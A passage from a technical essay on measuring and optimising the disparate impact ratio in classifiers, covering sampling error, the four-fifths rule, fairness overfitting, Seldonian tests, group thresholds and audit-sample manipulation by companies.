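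An accuracy floor would probably have excluded the Lending Club result. Predicting that nobody defaults is right for 80% of borrowers, so with λ = 0.05 the floor would be at least 0.76. A model that flags 40% of borrowers can reach 0.76 only by catching 90% of the defaults. This model is unlikely to do that, because it ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter only 71% of the time. But a milder version of the same change could pass, because the floor only limits how far the rates can shift.

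Narla answers that the ratio should be read alongside the rates behind it. This is a good answer because anyone who can compute the ratio already has the rates, and comparing them before and after would have exposed both cases. But a search that maximises DI doesn't make this comparison, so the problem needs an extra condition. One could require that no group's positive rate falls below its rate under the most accurate classifier. For the ten people, starting from a threshold of 0.5, this keeps the solution that accepts 80% of each group and rules out the one that accepts 20%.

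Group rates also can't show whether acceptance benefits people. A borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one the lender refused. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) therefore constrains these later consequences directly and uses historical data to estimate them.

### How much a sample ratio can vary

Suppose a classifier accepts 40 of 100 people in one group and 50 of 100 in another, so the measured DI is 0.8. To find the uncertainty, one can work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose variance is roughly

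(1 − r₀)/(n₀ × r₀) + (1 − r₁)/(n₁ × r₁).

Here that is 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.025, which gives a standard error of 0.158. Moving 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 1.09. The data are compatible with a serious disparity and with none. A ratio above 1 would mean that the group with the lower rate in the sample has the higher rate in the population. With 10,000 people in each group, the interval is 0.78 to 0.83, which is still too wide to tell whether the classifier passes the four-fifths rule.

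*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) gives a similar interval for the ratio itself, without the logarithm, and uses it to test whether DI exceeds a chosen level. For the 200 people above, the interval would run from about 0.55 to 1.05. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, warn that the estimate can be unstable when the groups differ greatly in size. With 50 people in the first group and 10,000 in the second, the same rates give an interval of 0.57 to 1.12, which is slightly wider than with 100 in each group, despite the much larger total.

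A fixed cut-off at 0.8 does not account for this uncertainty. If two groups of 100 have the same true rate of 0.5, the measured ratio falls below 0.8 in about 12% of samples. If both true rates are 0.1, it falls below 0.8 in more than half of samples. The opposite error is also common. A classifier with true rates of 0.35 and 0.5 (a DI of 0.7) passes in about 22% of samples. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculates both kinds of error for a range of passing rates and finds that the rule misses many real cases of disparate impact and often flags fair practices.

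Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, likewise call the rule a crude measure that flags both too much and too little, and say that developers are mistaken to rely on it to comply with the law. The guideline itself is more nuanced than the way people usually apply it. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below four fifths may not count as adverse impact when the difference rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and a ratio above four fifths may count when the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

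The problem gets worse with more groups, because DI is the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest. If ten groups of 100 people all have a true rate of 0.5, the lowest measured rate will be about 0.42 on average and the highest about 0.58, for a DI of roughly 0.73. Each group needs about 190 people for the typical DI to reach 0.8, even though the classifier treats all ten groups identically.

Very small groups can reverse a study's findings. Narla's COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and at least one of these groups was at an extreme in every COMPAS result. With all groups included, post-processing seemed to widen the largest gap in positive rates for logistic regression from 0.545 to 0.714. When those eight of the 1,235 people were excluded, it narrowed the gap from 0.385 to 0.187. Excluding small groups makes the figures more stable but leaves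 those groups unassessed. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) instead proposes tests that adapt to the size of each group, including groups defined by several attributes at once.

### Why maximising the ratio rewards luck

Sampling error can raise or lower the ratio of a classifier chosen in advance. When a search picks the classifier with the highest ratio, sampling error tends to have raised that ratio.

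Suppose 20 classifiers each have positive prediction rates of 0.375 and 0.5 for the two groups in the population, and so a true DI of 0.75. On a training sample with 1,000 people per group, their measured ratios vary with a standard error of about 0.04. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 ratios will be about 0.83 on average. A search for the highest ratio would choose that classifier, which passes the four-fifths rule on the training data but will probably fail it on new data. In practice, neighbouring thresholds produce mostly the same decisions, so their errors are closely related and each extra trial raises the highest measured ratio by less, but a search may try thousands of thresholds.

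The ratio is especially noisy when a classifier accepts few people, so peaks often occur by chance there. In the ten-person example, raising the threshold from 0.79 to 0.82 to 0.86 moves the DI from 0.5 to 1 to 0, because at most two people in each group remain above the threshold. There is no reason to expect the peak at 0.82 to reappear with ten new people.

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They compared ordinary training with three methods that add a fairness term to the loss. All four looked fairer on the training data than on new data, especially when training data was scarce. With some of the fairness methods, this gap was twice as large as with ordinary training. They studied differences in average predictions, not the ratio, but the cause is the same.

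They also proved an upper limit on the average discrepancy. It grows with the amount of information that the trained model carries about its training data, and with

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2).

For 1,000 people, this sum is about five times as large with groups of 950 and 50 as with two groups of 500. A small group therefore makes the ratio harder to measure and easier to overfit.

The amount of data also seems to matter in the experiments of Cotter and colleagues. One of their methods met its fairness limits on the bank marketing data, with 31,647 training examples, both in training and on new data. On COMPAS, with 4,320 training examples, it met the limits in training but exceeded them by 0.081 on a validation set of 612 people and by 0.015 on a test set of 1,225. The two tasks used different fairness criteria, so data size may not explain the whole difference.

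One remedy is to improve the ratio on data the model hasn't trained on, which the OxonFair toolkit can do. In Narla's study, random forests had almost memorised their training data, and thresholds chosen on that data worked badly on other data. On a health care data set, those thresholds raised the gap in positive rates from 0.089 to 0.253. When Narla set aside a quarter of the training data for choosing thresholds, the gap fell instead, from 0.086 to 0.037.

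But a search can overfit the held-out data too. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) recommends using a separate validation set to enforce the constraints. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) added a fairness penalty, computed on held-out medical and face images, to the training objective, and fairness on the test data got worse. This is probably because the penalty influences every parameter in the network, whereas the 2018 approach uses the held-out data to set only the weights of the constraints.

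### A test on data the search has not seen

A safer approach is to use the held-out data only once, to accept or reject a finished classifier. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a family of algorithms around this idea and named them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour, a limit for it and a permitted probability of failure δ, such as 5%. The algorithm then works as follows:

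1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the later test.
3. Use the second part to compute a confidence bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The probability that the algorithm returns a classifier that breaks the limit is at most δ. This guarantee holds no matter how much the search in step 2 overfit the first part of the data, because the search did not use the second part.

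A sample ratio is a biased estimate of the true one, so the standard bounds can't be applied to it directly. Thomas and colleagues therefore compute an interval for each group's positive rate and combine the two. Suppose the second part of the data gives rates of 0.45 and 0.50, so the measured DI is 0.90. With 1,000 people per group and a total failure probability of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, puts each true rate within 0.047 of the measured one. The guaranteed DI is then (0.45 − 0.047)/(0.50 + 0.047), or about 0.74, and the classifier fails a test at 0.8. It would need about 2,840 people per group to pass. The interval based on the logarithm would need only about 430, but its guarantee is approximate.

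Their experiment used nine entrance exam scores to predict whether Brazilian university students would have a grade average of at least 3.0, and required a DI of at least 0.8 between men and women. They drew 250 training samples of each size from data on 43,303 students. The Seldonian classifiers violated this requirement in fewer than 5% of trials at every size. The covariance method of Zafar and colleagues, which offers no such guarantee, often violated it when the training sample was small. The Seldonian method's reliability came with lower accuracy in some cases, and on small samples the method often returned no classifier.

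Thomas and colleagues ran the search in step 2 with CMA-ES, a gradient-free evolutionary method, so their work also shows that exact ratios can be combined with statistical guarantees. They maximised accuracy under a limit on DI, but the reverse should work just as well. A search could use the first part of the data to maximise DI while keeping accuracy above a minimum, and the second part could then provide lower bounds on both DI and accuracy.

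The test becomes unreliable if people repeat it until a candidate passes. If every candidate is unfair and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is 64%. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the test data. For this reason, Narla recommends monitoring classifiers continuously after deployment, although the study tested its monitor only on simulated changes.

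A later paper, *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023), extends these guarantees to the internal features that a model passes on to other models. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a model that someone else has trained. A buyer could still use the same kind of test to check a vendor's classifier, but not to repair it.

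### What blind training costs

Zafar and colleagues, like others who want to avoid disparate treatment, use group membership during training but not when making decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) that this restriction lowers accuracy and can harm the people it is meant to help.

They prove that the most accurate rule satisfying a p%-rule uses a separate threshold for each group. Let q be the probability that a person has label 1, given their features and their group. The argument then goes as follows:

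1. Accepting a person instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.
2. The ratio depends on how many people the rule accepts in each group, but not on which ones.
3. For any fixed pair of positive rates, the best choice is therefore to accept the people with the highest q in each group, which amounts to one threshold per group.
4. The best rule under the p%-rule has some pair of positive rates, so it must take this form. A blind rule with the same rates is less accurate unless it makes the same decisions.

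The same reasoning covers the accuracy-constrained problem. For every blind classifier, there is a rule with group thresholds that has the same DI and at least the same accuracy, so blind training can never have the better trade-off curve. But the proof assumes that q is known exactly. The advantage of group thresholds may shrink or disappear when the probabilities are estimated, especially for a small group.

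Lipton and colleagues compared group thresholds with the covariance method on five public data sets. They found the highest ratio the covariance method could reach, then the best ratio group thresholds could reach at the same accuracy. Each ratio below is the protected group's rate divided by the other group's, so it can exceed 1.

| Data set | Protected group | No constraint | Covariance method | Group thresholds |
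|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Women | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Bank marketing | Married | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit default | Women | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee departures | Married | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer departures | Married | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Some of the difference arises because the covariance method is a weak proxy for the ratio, as Lipton and colleagues acknowledge, so a blind method that optimised the exact ratio might come closer. In three of the data sets, the positive label is something undesirable, such as a default, so they test the mathematics better than they test access to a benefit.

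Their other objection concerns individuals. A blind classifier has to infer from other features which group each person probably belongs to. In an artificial hiring example, men on average have more work experience and women have longer hair, and past employers looked only at experience. The covariance method made the hiring rates for men and women almost equal by favoring long hair. It rejected several women with short hair and more than 12 years of experience, whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted less experienced men with long hair.

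Something similar happened with real applications to a computer science master's programme. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated past bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Training with the covariance method then changed 43 admissions in the test data to rejections. Five of those students were women, and each resembled male applicants in her other features. The method raised the ratio from 0.714 to 0.776, while group thresholds reached a slightly higher 0.783 at the same accuracy. Group thresholds could bring the ratio close to 1 with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point.

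The legal objection to group thresholds is that they are disparate treatment. This objection is especially strong for employment tests in the United States, because Title VII has expressly prohibited different cut-off scores by race or sex since 1991. Lipton and colleagues answer that the legality of using group membership in an algorithm is debated more generally, and that blind training may not be legally safe either. If the other features completely reveal group membership, a flexible enough blind classifier can reproduce any set of group thresholds. It would then meet the technical definition of equal treatment while making the same decisions that the law might forbid.

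The legal reply gives a firm a good reason to accept the harm from blind training, but it doesn't remove that harm. The firm can at least measure it by counting the members of the disadvantaged group whom the most accurate classifier would accept and the fairer one rejects. It could also limit that number during the search. Lipton and colleagues show that group thresholds remain optimal even under a requirement that nobody in the disadvantaged group lose an acceptance.

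### When the audited company chooses the sample

A company that knows an auditor will compute DI can raise the reported figure without changing its classifier. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied the case where a company hands over a sample of its data and a supervisory authority can compare the sample with the full data set. They altered samples by changing which people appeared in them, or by changing those people's recorded groups, decisions or other features. They checked whether statistical tests could distinguish the altered samples from unaltered random ones.

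The table shows the highest ratio they achieved without failing any of seven tests, for samples of 10% and 20% of the data.

| Data set | True DI | 10% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No increase |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
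| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Manipulation was easiest when the true ratio was close to 0.8 or when positive cases were rare. In the bank fraud data, only about 1% of cases are positive, so a few changes were enough. Larger samples always made manipulation harder.

The seven tests used four ways of comparing distributions. Tests based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how probable each combination of values is in the sample and in the full data, were the most effective at detecting cruder changes, in which the team directly altered people's features or their recorded groups and decisions. On three of the data sets, they detected every such sample. Tests based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, missed some of these. Samples that changed only the mix of real people were harder to detect,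 and no single test reliably detected every kind of change.

Sampling error explains part of the difficulty. A 10% sample of the Adult test data contains 500 people. If a third are women and the positive rates are 8% for women and 25% for men, a sample drawn at random could easily have a ratio from 0.19 to 0.55. A test that rejected samples with a ratio of 0.54 would therefore reject some randomly drawn samples too. The income samples had 2,000 people, and chance is a much less plausible explanation for a rise from 0.67 to 0.95.

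Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to ask for large samples, combine several tests and not let the company choose the sample. An authority with access to the full data can measure DI without a sample, though comparing the sample with the full data may still reveal an attempt to deceive. None of this helps if the company uses one classifier during the audit and another afterwards, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions only under test conditions. To rule that out, the auditor needs records of the decisions people actually received.
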